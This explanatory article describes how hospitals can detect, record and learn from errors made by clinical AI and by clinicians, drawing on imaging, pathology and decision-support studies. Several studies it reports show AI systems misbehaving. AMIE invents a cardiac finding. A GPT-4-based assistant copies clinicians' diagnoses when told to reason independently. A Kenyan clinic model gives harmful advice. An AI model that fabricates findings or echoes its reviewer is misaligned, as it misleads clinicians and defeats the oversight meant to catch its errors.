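# How health systems can correct and learn from the errors of clinical AI and of clinicians

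## What the feedback loop is and which errors it is meant to correct

Clinical AI is software that sorts patients, images or records into categories, such as bleeding or no bleeding, sepsis or no sepsis. Both the software and clinicians sometimes choose the wrong category, often for different patients, so a hospital can use each to catch some of the other's errors. A feedback loop is the process in which the hospital notices such an error, finds out what was true, and uses the answer to change what its clinicians and software do afterwards.

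In an invented example, an 80-year-old man falls at home and has a head CT at two in the morning. The hospital runs a commercial program that checks scans for bleeding inside the skull, alerts the radiologist to suspicious ones and moves them up the reading list. It does not flag this scan. The radiology resident on call reads it anyway and sees a thin bright band along the tentorium, a fold of membrane towards the back of the brain. She reports a subdural haemorrhage a few millimetres thick.

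The patient is invented, but the error is common. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran a program made by the company Aidoc on 2,153 emergency head scans in Geneva. The program missed 53 of 331 haemorrhages. Of those missed, 19 were acute subdural bleeds 2 to 5 mm thick, mainly along the tentorium or the falx, the membrane between the two halves of the brain.

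The medical team treats the man based on the resident's report. Her rejection of the model's output is called an override. If nobody does anything more, his record will contain the right diagnosis, but nothing will link it to the model's miss. A correction is an additional entry that makes this link, states that the output was wrong, and gives the right answer if someone knows it.

So far that answer rests only on the resident's judgment. Thickened membrane, which explained 35 of the program's 101 false alarms in Geneva, can look like blood to a resident too. A senior radiologist therefore re-reads the scan, perhaps alongside a second scan from the next day. This step, called adjudication, decides who was right. It relies on a reference standard, the best available evidence of the truth about the case, which for other conditions may be a biopsy or the verdict of an expert panel. If the bleed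 is real, the hospital now has a confirmed correction. It can tell the resident that she was right and add the scan to a collection of confirmed errors, from which the manufacturer may one day train a new version. The program will keep missing bleeds like this one until that version arrives.

### What a correction changes, and how fast

Most clinical models in use do not change when a clinician corrects them. Manufacturers generally lock an AI device once a regulator has authorised it, and any later modification needs controlled validation and regulatory assessment (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *AEGIS*, 2026). By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 AI devices. The FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance the changes a manufacturer may make without a new application. But only 28 of the 168 devices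 authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

The situation is similar elsewhere. In the European Union, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell static models, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China does not allow a device to learn while in use.

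Even with a plan in place, updates come in batches. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such update to Fibresolve, a device used in diagnosing a scarring lung disease. The updated device had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in the retraining, and to do no worse than the old version in patient subgroups.

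One correction can therefore feed three loops that run at different speeds. The fastest corrects the case at hand. In the example it took minutes, because the resident looked at the scan while the patient was still in the department. This loop benefits the patient himself and needs no change to the software.

Teaching the clinician takes longer, usually weeks, because someone has to establish the correct diagnosis and report it to the person who read the scan. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, studied a Stockholm hospital where an on-call radiologist, typically a resident, reads each emergency head scan and a board-certified colleague reads it again within a few days. Over five months, the first readers missed 24 of the 176 haemorrhages in the study. A department can learn from 24 misses, but 49 people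 did the first readings, so the average reader missed about one haemorrhage every ten months and would learn slowly from her own confirmed errors alone.

The loop that changes the model takes months at best. A developer can learn little about how to alter a model from one scan, so it has to collect many and then test the altered model. It may also have to wait to find out whether the model was right. Curcin, Delaney and colleagues point out in *Learning Health Systems provide a glide path to safe landing for AI* that a missed cancer may not come to light for months, or at all if the patient does not return. A model in use can also change the outcomes from which its successor would learn.

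Curcin and colleagues list possible changes besides retraining (fitting the model again on newer data): recalibration (adjusting the stated probabilities to match observed rates), a different alert threshold, a change in the clinical workflow, and full redevelopment.

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, use the term "data-action latency" for the time between a change in the data and the response to it. This time varies widely in their examples. Researchers update QRISK, a British score for cardiovascular risk, every year. The second version of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of heart surgery, came out some 13 years after the first, although surgical outcomes had improved quickly and the first version had soon gone out of date.

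### The learning health system

The idea that a hospital should learn from its own records is older than most of the AI now in use. It took shape at a July 2006 workshop, summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *The Learning Healthcare System* (2007). Participants complained that randomised trials took too long, cost too much and often did not generalise to ordinary patients. They wanted knowledge to be a "natural outgrowth" of delivering care.

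In one of their examples, which involved no AI, researchers used prescription and diagnosis records at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, to show that the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death. The finding contributed to the manufacturer's decision to withdraw the drug.

A learning health system routinely analyses data from its own care and uses the findings to change its practice. *Charting progress in learning health systems* (Ellis, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the Institute of Medicine widened the definition in 2013 to ask that science, informatics, incentives and culture all serve continuous improvement, with patients as active participants. Charles Friedman of the University of Michigan and his colleagues reduced the idea to a cycle. *A framework for value-creating learning health systems* describes the cycle's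 three processes as turning data into knowledge, applying the knowledge to change performance, and recording the changed performance as new data.

The head scan example fits this cycle. The data are the scans, the program's outputs and the adjudicated diagnoses. The knowledge is that the program tends to miss thin bleeds along the tentorium. The hospital can act on this without waiting for a change to the model, by telling its radiologists to check the tentorium whenever the program raises no flag. Scans from the following months then show whether the advice worked.

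The example also shows why a model in use is only one component of a learning health system, a point that Gourishankar and Shalhout (2026) make about predictive tools in general in *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease*. The model supplies predictions, and the people and procedures around it have to do the monitoring and decide what to change. The original learning health system framework predates modern AI systems, as Zai, Adibuzzaman and colleagues (2026) note in *The HALO Model*, and does not explain how a health system should monitor and recalibrate a model as part of the cycle.

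Of the 226 articles on learning health systems that Ellis and colleagues reviewed, 146 were theoretical and only 80 described a system that had been implemented.

### What counts as a misclassification

The errors to correct differ between three kinds of system. One is a risk score, which uses values from a patient's record to compute a probability, such as the chance of developing sepsis. Zai and colleagues count prediction and risk stratification among the dominant uses of clinical AI today. A risk estimate of 20% is not wrong just because the patient stays well, since four in five patients with that estimate should. Patients can be misclassified only once the hospital picks a cut-off and treats everyone above it as positive.

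An image reader reports that a finding is present or absent, often with a mark on the image. Whether that report counts as an error depends on the standard used. In Stockholm, a scan with several haemorrhages counted as correctly read if the reader or program found at least one. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* applied a much stricter test, comparing a program with radiologists' reports on the presence, number, size and location of nodules. The two disagreed on 546 of 650 scans, and an adjudicating radiologist sided with the original report in all but two of these. A hospital that logged every such disagreement as a possible clinical error would have used a great deal of expert time and found very few errors in the reports.

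When a language model drafts notes or gives advice, a misclassification is a statement that puts the patient in the wrong category. For example, the model might write in a discharge summary that a patient takes no blood thinner when she does, or give advice for indigestion to someone having a heart attack. Omitting the blood thinner from the summary can do the same harm. Free text has no fixed list of categories, so someone has to decide which statements matter before anyone can count the errors.

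### The basic measures

For a yes-or-no finding, every case has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a real bleed that the reader reports, and a false negative is one that the reader misses. A true negative is a clear scan that the reader calls clear, and a false positive is one on which the reader reports a bleed. The table gives the counts from Stockholm for the first radiologist, Aidoc's program and the weakest of the three programs, whose maker asked to stay anonymous. Of the 3,902 scans, 176 showed a haemorrhage.

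| | True positives | False negatives | True negatives | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 152 | 24 | 3,705 | 21 | 86.4% | 99.4% | 87.9% |
| Aidoc | 159 | 17 | 3,687 | 39 | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| Program A | 108 | 68 | 3,621 | 105 | 61.4% | 97.2% | 50.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the reader finds: 159 / (159 + 17) for Aidoc. Specificity is the share of clear scans that the reader calls clear: 3,687 / (3,687 + 39). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that mark a real bleed: 159 / (159 + 39).

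Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. In Geneva, 15.4% of the scans showed a haemorrhage, and Aidoc's program had a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 94.4% and a positive predictive value of 73.2%. With the same sensitivity and specificity at Stockholm's prevalence of 4.5%, the positive predictive value would fall to about 41%, so more than half the alarms would be false.

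Three further terms apply to systems that produce a score:

- The decision threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert. Lowering it catches more real cases and also produces more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.
- Calibration is the agreement between stated and observed risk. Among 100 patients with a stated risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have the condition.
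- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A hospital that tracks only a model's AUC can miss a serious failure, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Afdideh and colleagues retrained a sepsis model repeatedly and, in the last round, deliberately fed it corrupted data. The AUC barely moved, from 0.922 at the start to 0.912, but sensitivity fell from 0.723 to 0.428. The model still ranked patients well, but most of those with sepsis now scored below the threshold.

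### Four joint cases

These measures describe one reader at a time, but a feedback loop depends on how the model's and the clinician's errors overlap. There are four possible combinations. The counts below cover only patients who had a haemorrhage and were calculated by subtraction from the figures in the two studies. The clinician is the resident in the Geneva study and the first radiologist in the Stockholm study. The model is Aidoc's program in both.

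| | Geneva (331 bleeds) | Stockholm (176 bleeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 272 | 142 |
| Only the model wrong | 47 | 10 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 6 | 17 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 7 |

In Geneva, a feedback loop would mostly collect corrections to the model, while in Stockholm the program would more often correct the radiologist. Neither study shows how many of these errors a hospital would catch, because the radiologists worked without the program's output. Järlevi and colleagues calculate that the first radiologist and Aidoc together would find 96.0% of haemorrhages, but they assume that the radiologist accepts every true flag and dismisses every false one, and real readers will do worse.

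When only the clinician is wrong, the model's flag starts the correction. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* describes a program that looked for blood clots in the lungs on 1,534 heart scans and flagged 27. A second program searched the written reports for those 27 scans and found a clot mentioned in only 10. Re-reading the other 17 scans confirmed a clot in 12 and ruled it out in 5. In two of those 12, the radiologist had reported the clot but the text search had overlooked it, so the apparent disagreement was a record-keeping error. Radiologists had missed the clots in the other 10.

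When the program and the radiologist are both wrong, they agree, so no disagreement reveals the error. If both miss a bleed, the program raises no flag, the radiologist reports a clear scan, and the case looks the same that day as one in which both are right. The same happens when both see a bleed that is not there. The 7 shared misses in Stockholm came to light only because the second radiologist or another program spotted the bleeding. Nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three programs had called clear, and the study counted them all as true negatives, so 7 is a minimum. Unchecked agreement therefore makes both the program and the radiologist look more accurate than they are. Geneva's 6 is also a minimum, because the senior radiologist's report served as the truth and the figures would omit any bleed that she also missed. A hospital can find such cases only by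 re-examining some of the scans on which everyone agreed or by waiting for the patient to come back.

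## Designing the review so that clinicians notice the model's errors

The radiologists in Geneva and Stockholm read their scans without seeing the program's output. In everyday use, clinicians usually see the output, often before they look at the case, and a wrong output can change their reading. If the resident in the head scan example had opened the scan knowing that the program had found nothing, she might have missed the thin bright band, and the hospital would have had no correction to record.

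Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite one's own evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes omission errors, in which the clinician misses something because the program did not flag it, from commission errors, in which she adopts a wrong output. Both keep corrections out of the feedback loop. How often they happen depends on the model, the task, the clinician and how the hospital arranges the review.

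### Experiments in which wrong advice prevailed

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a category falsely presented as an AI system's suggestion, and for 12 of them the category was deliberately wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

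Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians on written descriptions of hospitalised patients. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) report in *From model failure to system harm*. Some clinicians saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions, but these did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

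In both experiments, clinicians judged one case at a time. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would discover that a classification was false if they could see the outcomes of a series of patients. In their first experiment, 105 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An "AI" labelled half of the 60 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was false, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

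The physicians treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones.

A physician could not tell from any single outcome that the label was false, because some patients in each group recovered and some did not. She had to compare recovery rates among the patients she had treated, and her own treatment choices made the label look true. At the average treatment rates, she would have seen about 19 recoveries among the 30 "high" patients and 14 among the 30 "low" ones, only because she gave an effective drug to more of the "high" patients.

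In the second experiment the drug did nothing, so that excuse does not apply. Another 118 physicians took part, and 70% of their patients recovered with or without the drug, so both groups had about 21 recoveries in 30. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of "high" and 37% of "low" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues recruited physicians online, gave them no medical history, and did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. They accept that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer to it in such an artificial setting. Even so, a hospital should not count on clinicians to work out from their own patients that a classification is wrong, so someone has to calculate the recovery rates and show them to the clinicians.

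### Studies in which review worked better

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, Google's experimental language model system. Subspecialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

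AMIE sometimes fabricated findings. In one case it reported excess muscular ridges in the heart's main pumping chamber, which the imaging report did not mention. AMIE withdrew the finding when the cardiologist questioned it. In another case AMIE treated two measurements of the heart's pumping function as contradictory and concluded that one was wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests.

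The cardiologists reported a fabrication of likely clinical significance in 6.5% of cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually identify fabrications, but this count omits any that the cardiologists failed to notice. The blinded error rates are better evidence that the review worked.

Two pathology studies compared each reader's assisted and unassisted readings of the same cases, so it is possible to count how often wrong advice overturned a correct reading and how often readers corrected a wrong one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised crossover trial run by the developers of the model, PulmoFoundation. Eight pathologists read 658 lung cases with and without the model, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. Of 5,264 pairs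 of readings, 477 went from wrong to right with the model's help and 32 went from right to wrong. In 12 of those 32, the pathologist had adopted a wrong output from the model.

Rosbach and colleagues found a much less favourable balance. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with a program's estimate on the screen. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 560 assisted readings, the experts changed 38 correct readings to wrong ones after seeing wrong advice, and 29 wrong readings to correct ones after seeing correct advice. Yet their estimates moved closer to the truth on average. The experts didn't repeat the readings without the program, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two readings by the same person.

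### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from how often the model was wrong. Guo and colleagues showed their pathologists a wrong output in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. The pathologists did not resist these errors especially well, and their final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of the 120. Rosbach and colleagues used a program that was highly accurate on only about half of the images, so their participants had many more chances to be misled.

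Study results also depend on whether the errors came from a real model. An experimenter who invents wrong advice can attach it to cases that readers would otherwise get right. Real models are more likely to fail on cases that are hard for people too. Of the 93 readings that matched PulmoFoundation's wrong output, 81 had also been wrong without it. Studies that use invented advice are therefore good for measuring how easily advice sways clinicians, but they exaggerate how often a good model will do harm.

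Some outputs are also much easier to check than others. A cardiologist can compare a claimed finding with the imaging report in a minute, but a pathologist has to count cells to verify a tumour percentage, and the physicians in the drug experiments would have needed to keep a tally.

Experience usually helps clinicians resist a model's errors, though the mammography experiment shows that it is not always enough. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast imaging cases with a right or wrong estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the correct management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in years four and five, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted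 detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar pattern for false alarms. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without the AI program and only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

Model errors also reach patient records in live care. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model used at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and in 67 of those 115 the harmful recommendation appeared in the final record. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure between care with and without the system, so harmful advice in a record does not always lead to a worse outcome.

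Making clinicians more suspicious of everything would not solve the problem. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also warns of algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. A hospital that changes its review should therefore count both the correct readings that clinicians change to wrong ones after seeing the model's output and the wrong readings that they correct.

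### Who reads first

In most clinical use, as Vinas and colleagues note, the clinician sees the model's output first. A hospital can instead have her record her own reading before the output appears. It then has two opinions on each case and can see where they differed, even if she later changes her mind. It can also count how often its clinicians changed a correct reading to a wrong one after seeing the output, and how often they corrected a wrong one. The clinician also keeps practising without help, which may protect her skills.

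Having clinicians read first takes longer, and it doesn't work well with some programs. For example, when a program moves suspicious head scans up the reading list, their position shows the clinician that the program flagged them. Clinicians who read first can also still defer to the AI once they see its output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* looked at why radiology residents revised their first readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, the reasons were fairly evenly divided among a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

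*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly, with 70 clinicians and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources, according to a short listing of the trial. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) adds that working with the AI was not clearly better than the AI alone. These results favour using the AI in either order, but they do not show which order helps clinicians catch its errors, because the accuracy figures combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong.

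The trial also showed that when the AI answered second, after seeing the clinician's diagnoses, it often repeated them despite instructions to reason independently. A second opinion that copies the first is of little use for finding errors. The Brighter Side of News reported in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that, in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses overlapped with the AI's in 48% of cases when the AI answered second, against 3% when it answered first.

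A hospital can avoid this by running the model without giving it the clinician's reading, and hiding the model's output until she has recorded her reading. If there isn't time to do this for every case, doing it for a random sample would still show how often the model changes clinicians' readings for better and for worse.

### Withholding advice and showing uncertainty

Health systems can also withhold a model's recommendation when it is likely to be wrong, so that the clinician reads the case without a misleading suggestion. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a strategy that reduced automation bias by withholding selected recommendations.

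It is hard to choose which outputs to withhold. A rule that withholds low-confidence outputs will miss the errors a model makes with high confidence, and it may also remove useful advice. In the trial by Guo and colleagues, the model improved accuracy at every level of its confidence, and the gain was largest on the cases that pathologists found hardest. A hospital should withhold advice only where its own data show that clinicians do better without it.

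If a program shows nothing both when it finds no bleed and when it cannot assess the scan, a radiologist may mistake the second case for the first. When the program cannot assess a scan, the screen should clearly show that no assessment was made. The hospital should still store the withheld output so that it can check later whether withholding it was right.

The hospital can display an uncertain output with a measure of its uncertainty instead of hiding it. This leaves the decision with the clinician and shows her which outputs need a closer look. But the measure helps only if it is well calibrated. A number can also make a mistake more convincing. The breast imaging residents all saw the cancer risk as a percentage, and percentages that were off by 33 to 80 points still misled the junior residents. Those percentages expressed the patient's risk, not the uncertainty of the model's estimate,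 and a display should clearly distinguish the two.

### Explanations

Results so far are discouraging on whether explanations help clinicians see that a model has relied on the wrong thing. Besides the experiment with 457 clinicians, Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues could see the cells that the program had detected and examples meant to explain its reasoning, but wrong advice still led them to abandon 38 correct readings.

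An explanation is most likely to help when it makes the output quicker to check. If a language model writes that a patient takes no blood thinner, a link to the medication list lets the clinician check the claim. A paragraph of plausible reasoning takes longer to read and may only make the claim more persuasive. A hospital should test any explanation on wrong outputs before adopting it, because an explanation that makes clinicians equally more likely to agree with right and wrong outputs has not improved the review.

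### Routing hard cases to a human

Because clinicians cannot give every case the same attention, routing sends cases on which the model is uncertain to fuller human review and gives confident ones less. Guo and colleagues estimated how much review this might save among consecutive patients at one hospital. If the model was confident that a sample was malignant, one pathologist would still sign the report but a second would not review it. This would have applied to 68.8% of 250 biopsies, and the model was right about all of them. It would also have applied to 83.0% of 271 frozen sections, which pathologists read while the patient is still in surgery, and the model was right about 99.1% of those.

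That leaves about two patients in 225 whose samples the model would have wrongly called malignant, with no second pathologist to notice the error. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers set the cut-offs using the same patients on whom they reported the results. The study did not change patients' care, so it does not show how carefully the remaining pathologist would read a case that the model had marked as clear-cut.

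When routing sends only the model's uncertain cases to full review, the hospital's feedback loop collects few corrections for confident errors, which are the ones that routing cannot catch. The hospital can limit this gap by also sending a random share of the confident cases to full review. The reviewers should not know how the model had routed each case.

### Planted test cases

When a model is rarely wrong, a hospital may wait a long time to learn whether its clinicians would notice an error. It can find out sooner by adding old cases to the reading list, each with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong model output. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend testing how users respond to incorrect advice, and planted cases extend that testing into routine work. Because the hospital already knows the diagnosis, it can also give clinicians immediate feedback.

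A test case must never enter a real patient's record or delay an urgent reading, so the software has to keep it separate and tell the reader it was a test as soon as they have finished. Clinicians should know in advance that tests will occur. If the tests are too frequent, readers will become more alert than usual and the results will overstate how well they perform in everyday practice.

Small numbers also limit what the results can be used for. If a clinician catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. That range is too wide to judge one person by, so the results are more useful for assessing a department or comparing two versions of the review.

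### Protected time

Checking a model's output takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts abandoned a correct reading after wrong advice 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4, and the experts gave the program's estimate more weight. The difference in error size is only suggestive because so few correct readings were abandoned.

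More time alone will therefore not prevent automation bias, but most of the other measures require it. A clinician cannot record an independent reading or open the source report if her schedule leaves only enough time to accept the output. PulmoFoundation cut the median reading time from 95 to 76 seconds. If a department immediately fills the time saved with extra cases, clinicians have no time to investigate the few outputs that look wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that clinicians need the authority to override the model as well as the time to check it.

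### Signs that review has become a formality

Even when a hospital requires clinicians to approve every output, they may not be checking for errors. An acceptance rate near 100% can be a sign of this, depending on how often the model is wrong. If a model errs in 20% of cases and clinicians accept 99% of its outputs, they are missing most of its errors. If it errs in 2.3% of cases, a perfect reviewer would accept 97.7% of outputs, and a reviewer who caught only about a fifth of the errors would accept 99.5%. Over 200 cases, the first would override about five outputs and the second about one, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably.

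A better measure is the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accepted, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest as an indicator for monitoring. Clinicians accepted 93 of 120 wrong outputs in the lung pathology trial, and 67 of 115 harmful recommendations reached the final record in the Kenyan clinics. To calculate this share, a hospital also needs to know which accepted outputs were wrong. It can find out by using planted cases and random re-readings.

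Review times also need careful interpretation. A lower average is not necessarily a bad sign, since the lung pathologists became both faster and more accurate. The hospital should look for reviews too short to examine the case, such as a head CT with hundreds of images approved in five seconds. Software logs can also show whether the clinician opened the images or source documents before accepting the output.

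Changes in clinicians' responses over a shift or several months can also help show whether they are still paying attention. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and that endoscopists respond less to a program's prompts over a series of procedures. Inattentive clinicians may therefore routinely dismiss alerts rather than accept them. Disagreement that falls over months is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped checking. If clinicians also catch fewer planted errors, they are checking less. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest that the hospital should then redesign the workflow, adjust the alerts, or restrict the model's use and test the review again.

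## Recording a correction so that it can be used

The hospital can learn from the resident's correction in the head scan example only if the record is detailed enough for someone who was not there to work out, weeks later, what the program received, what it produced and why she disagreed.

### What the record should contain

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimal record for software that recommends treatments. It holds the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken, the clinician's identity, the payment contract and the later outcome. A hospital that wants to correct a model should add the model's version, its confidence and the clinician's reason. The table shows such a record for the resident's scan, with invented details.

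| Field | Entry | What the hospital cannot learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | Head CT, 5 mm slices only; age 80 | Whether the model misread the bleed or never received images that showed it clearly |
| Model version | 4.2, installed on 3 March | Whether a newer version has already fixed the error |
| Output and confidence | No flag; score 0.31, alert threshold 0.50 | Whether a lower threshold would have caught the bleed |
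| Clinician and action | Second-year resident, read before seeing the output; reported a 4 mm subdural haemorrhage | What the right answer might be, and whether the output influenced her |
| Reason | "Missed finding"; tentorium marked on two slices | Which kind of bleed the program tends to miss |
| Time | Output at 02:09, report at 02:21 | Which came first, and which test results existed by then |
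| Later outcome | Scan the next day shows the same bleed; senior radiologist agrees | Whether the resident was right |

The software should save the model's inputs when the model produces its output, because the chart keeps changing. If a blood test comes back an hour after a sepsis model scores a patient, anyone who opens the chart the next day will see the result and may conclude that the model failed to account for it.

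*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a Brussels hospital where a language model answers clinicians' questions about their patients. One user flagged an answer because it left out pathology results, which the model could not use because the hospital's software had not indexed them correctly. Retraining the model would not have fixed this error. The hospital also records which build of the model produced each answer, so that it can trace a complaint to that build.

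The outcome is known last, sometimes months later. Singh and colleagues give examples such as blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital admission within 90 days. The record therefore has to stay open for later entries, including the result of adjudication.

A hospital should log the outputs that clinicians accepted as well as those they overrode, so that it can compare the number of errors with the total number of outputs. Forty misses in 400 scans is a much worse record than forty in 40,000. These logs hold patient data and may become legal evidence, so before logging starts, the hospital should decide who can see them.

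### Where corrections come from

The simplest deliberate correction is a flag, a single click that marks an output as wrong. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about programs that read chest X-rays. The radiologists called feedback a must-have and especially wanted to report recurring false alarms, such as nipple shadows or heart monitor leads marked as disease.

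The AI experts said that knowing the type of error, its location and its cause would help them refine a model much more than knowing only whether its output was right or wrong. But they also warned that clinicians would not use anything that slowed them down, and one pointed out that an extra click on a task done 100 times is 100 extra clicks.

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong suggest a compromise in which the radiologist confirms or rejects the output with one click and can add a location or comment. They did not test this design, so it is unclear how often radiologists would add either.

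The more cases or recommendations a clinician handles, the less time feedback on each can take. The Thai radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day, so ten seconds of feedback on each would take about five minutes. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician on a chronic-care platform responds to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Ten seconds of feedback on each would take 67 to 100 minutes a week, which is why they advise one or two clicks.

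Some systems ask the clinician to choose a reason from a list. This produces useful data only if she has time to choose and the list contains her reason. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals whose software required a reason for every override. In 37.7% of cases the physician chose "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43.3% "physician approved override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. Physicians typed 13,461 comments, of which 68% were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

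Even labels given in good faith can be inconsistent. In the Brussels feedback, a complaint about a missing family doctor is labelled once as a factual error and once as an omission. Free-text comments can clear up such cases. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarise the comments, although a summary cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

When correcting a program that reads medical images, marking the region is especially useful because it shows the developer which part of the image the program got wrong. If the program raises a false alarm, it has usually marked the spot already and the radiologist only has to reject the mark, but if it misses something, she has to draw the mark herself. A hospital that makes drawing awkward will therefore get much less detailed reports of misses than of false alarms.

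Recording edits to drafted text takes no extra effort, since the clinician has to correct the draft anyway. If a draft discharge summary leaves out a blood thinner and she adds it, the software can compare the two versions and recover both the error and the right answer. The same applies when she changes the dose in a drug order. Singh and colleagues consider a modification more informative than a rejection, because it shows that the recommendation was nearly right and how it should change. But many edits only change the style, so someone has to pick out those that changed the meaning. A draft may also go unedited because nobody read it.

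In a silent override, the clinician ignores the output and does something else. Hospitals can find these overrides by comparing the model's outputs with the final reports, a fairly common approach among the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. For treatments, the software can link a rejected recommendation to the clinician's next order for the same patient, so that the hospital knows what she preferred as well as what she rejected.

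Comparing AI outputs with clinicians' reports covers every case and takes none of the clinicians' time, but it doesn't show why they disagree, and it makes mistakes. In the study of lung clots on heart scans, for example, the text search missed two clots that radiologists had reported. A sensible approach is to compare every case, offer clinicians a one-click flag, and ask them for a reason and a marked region only for a small random sample of disagreements.

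### Why volunteered feedback is skewed

At the Brussels hospital, 28 physicians tried the language model for a month and rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. Over five months, 1,028 people used it and left 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues suggest that clinicians were busy, faced no consequences for not rating answers, and had little reason to rate an answer that was good enough.

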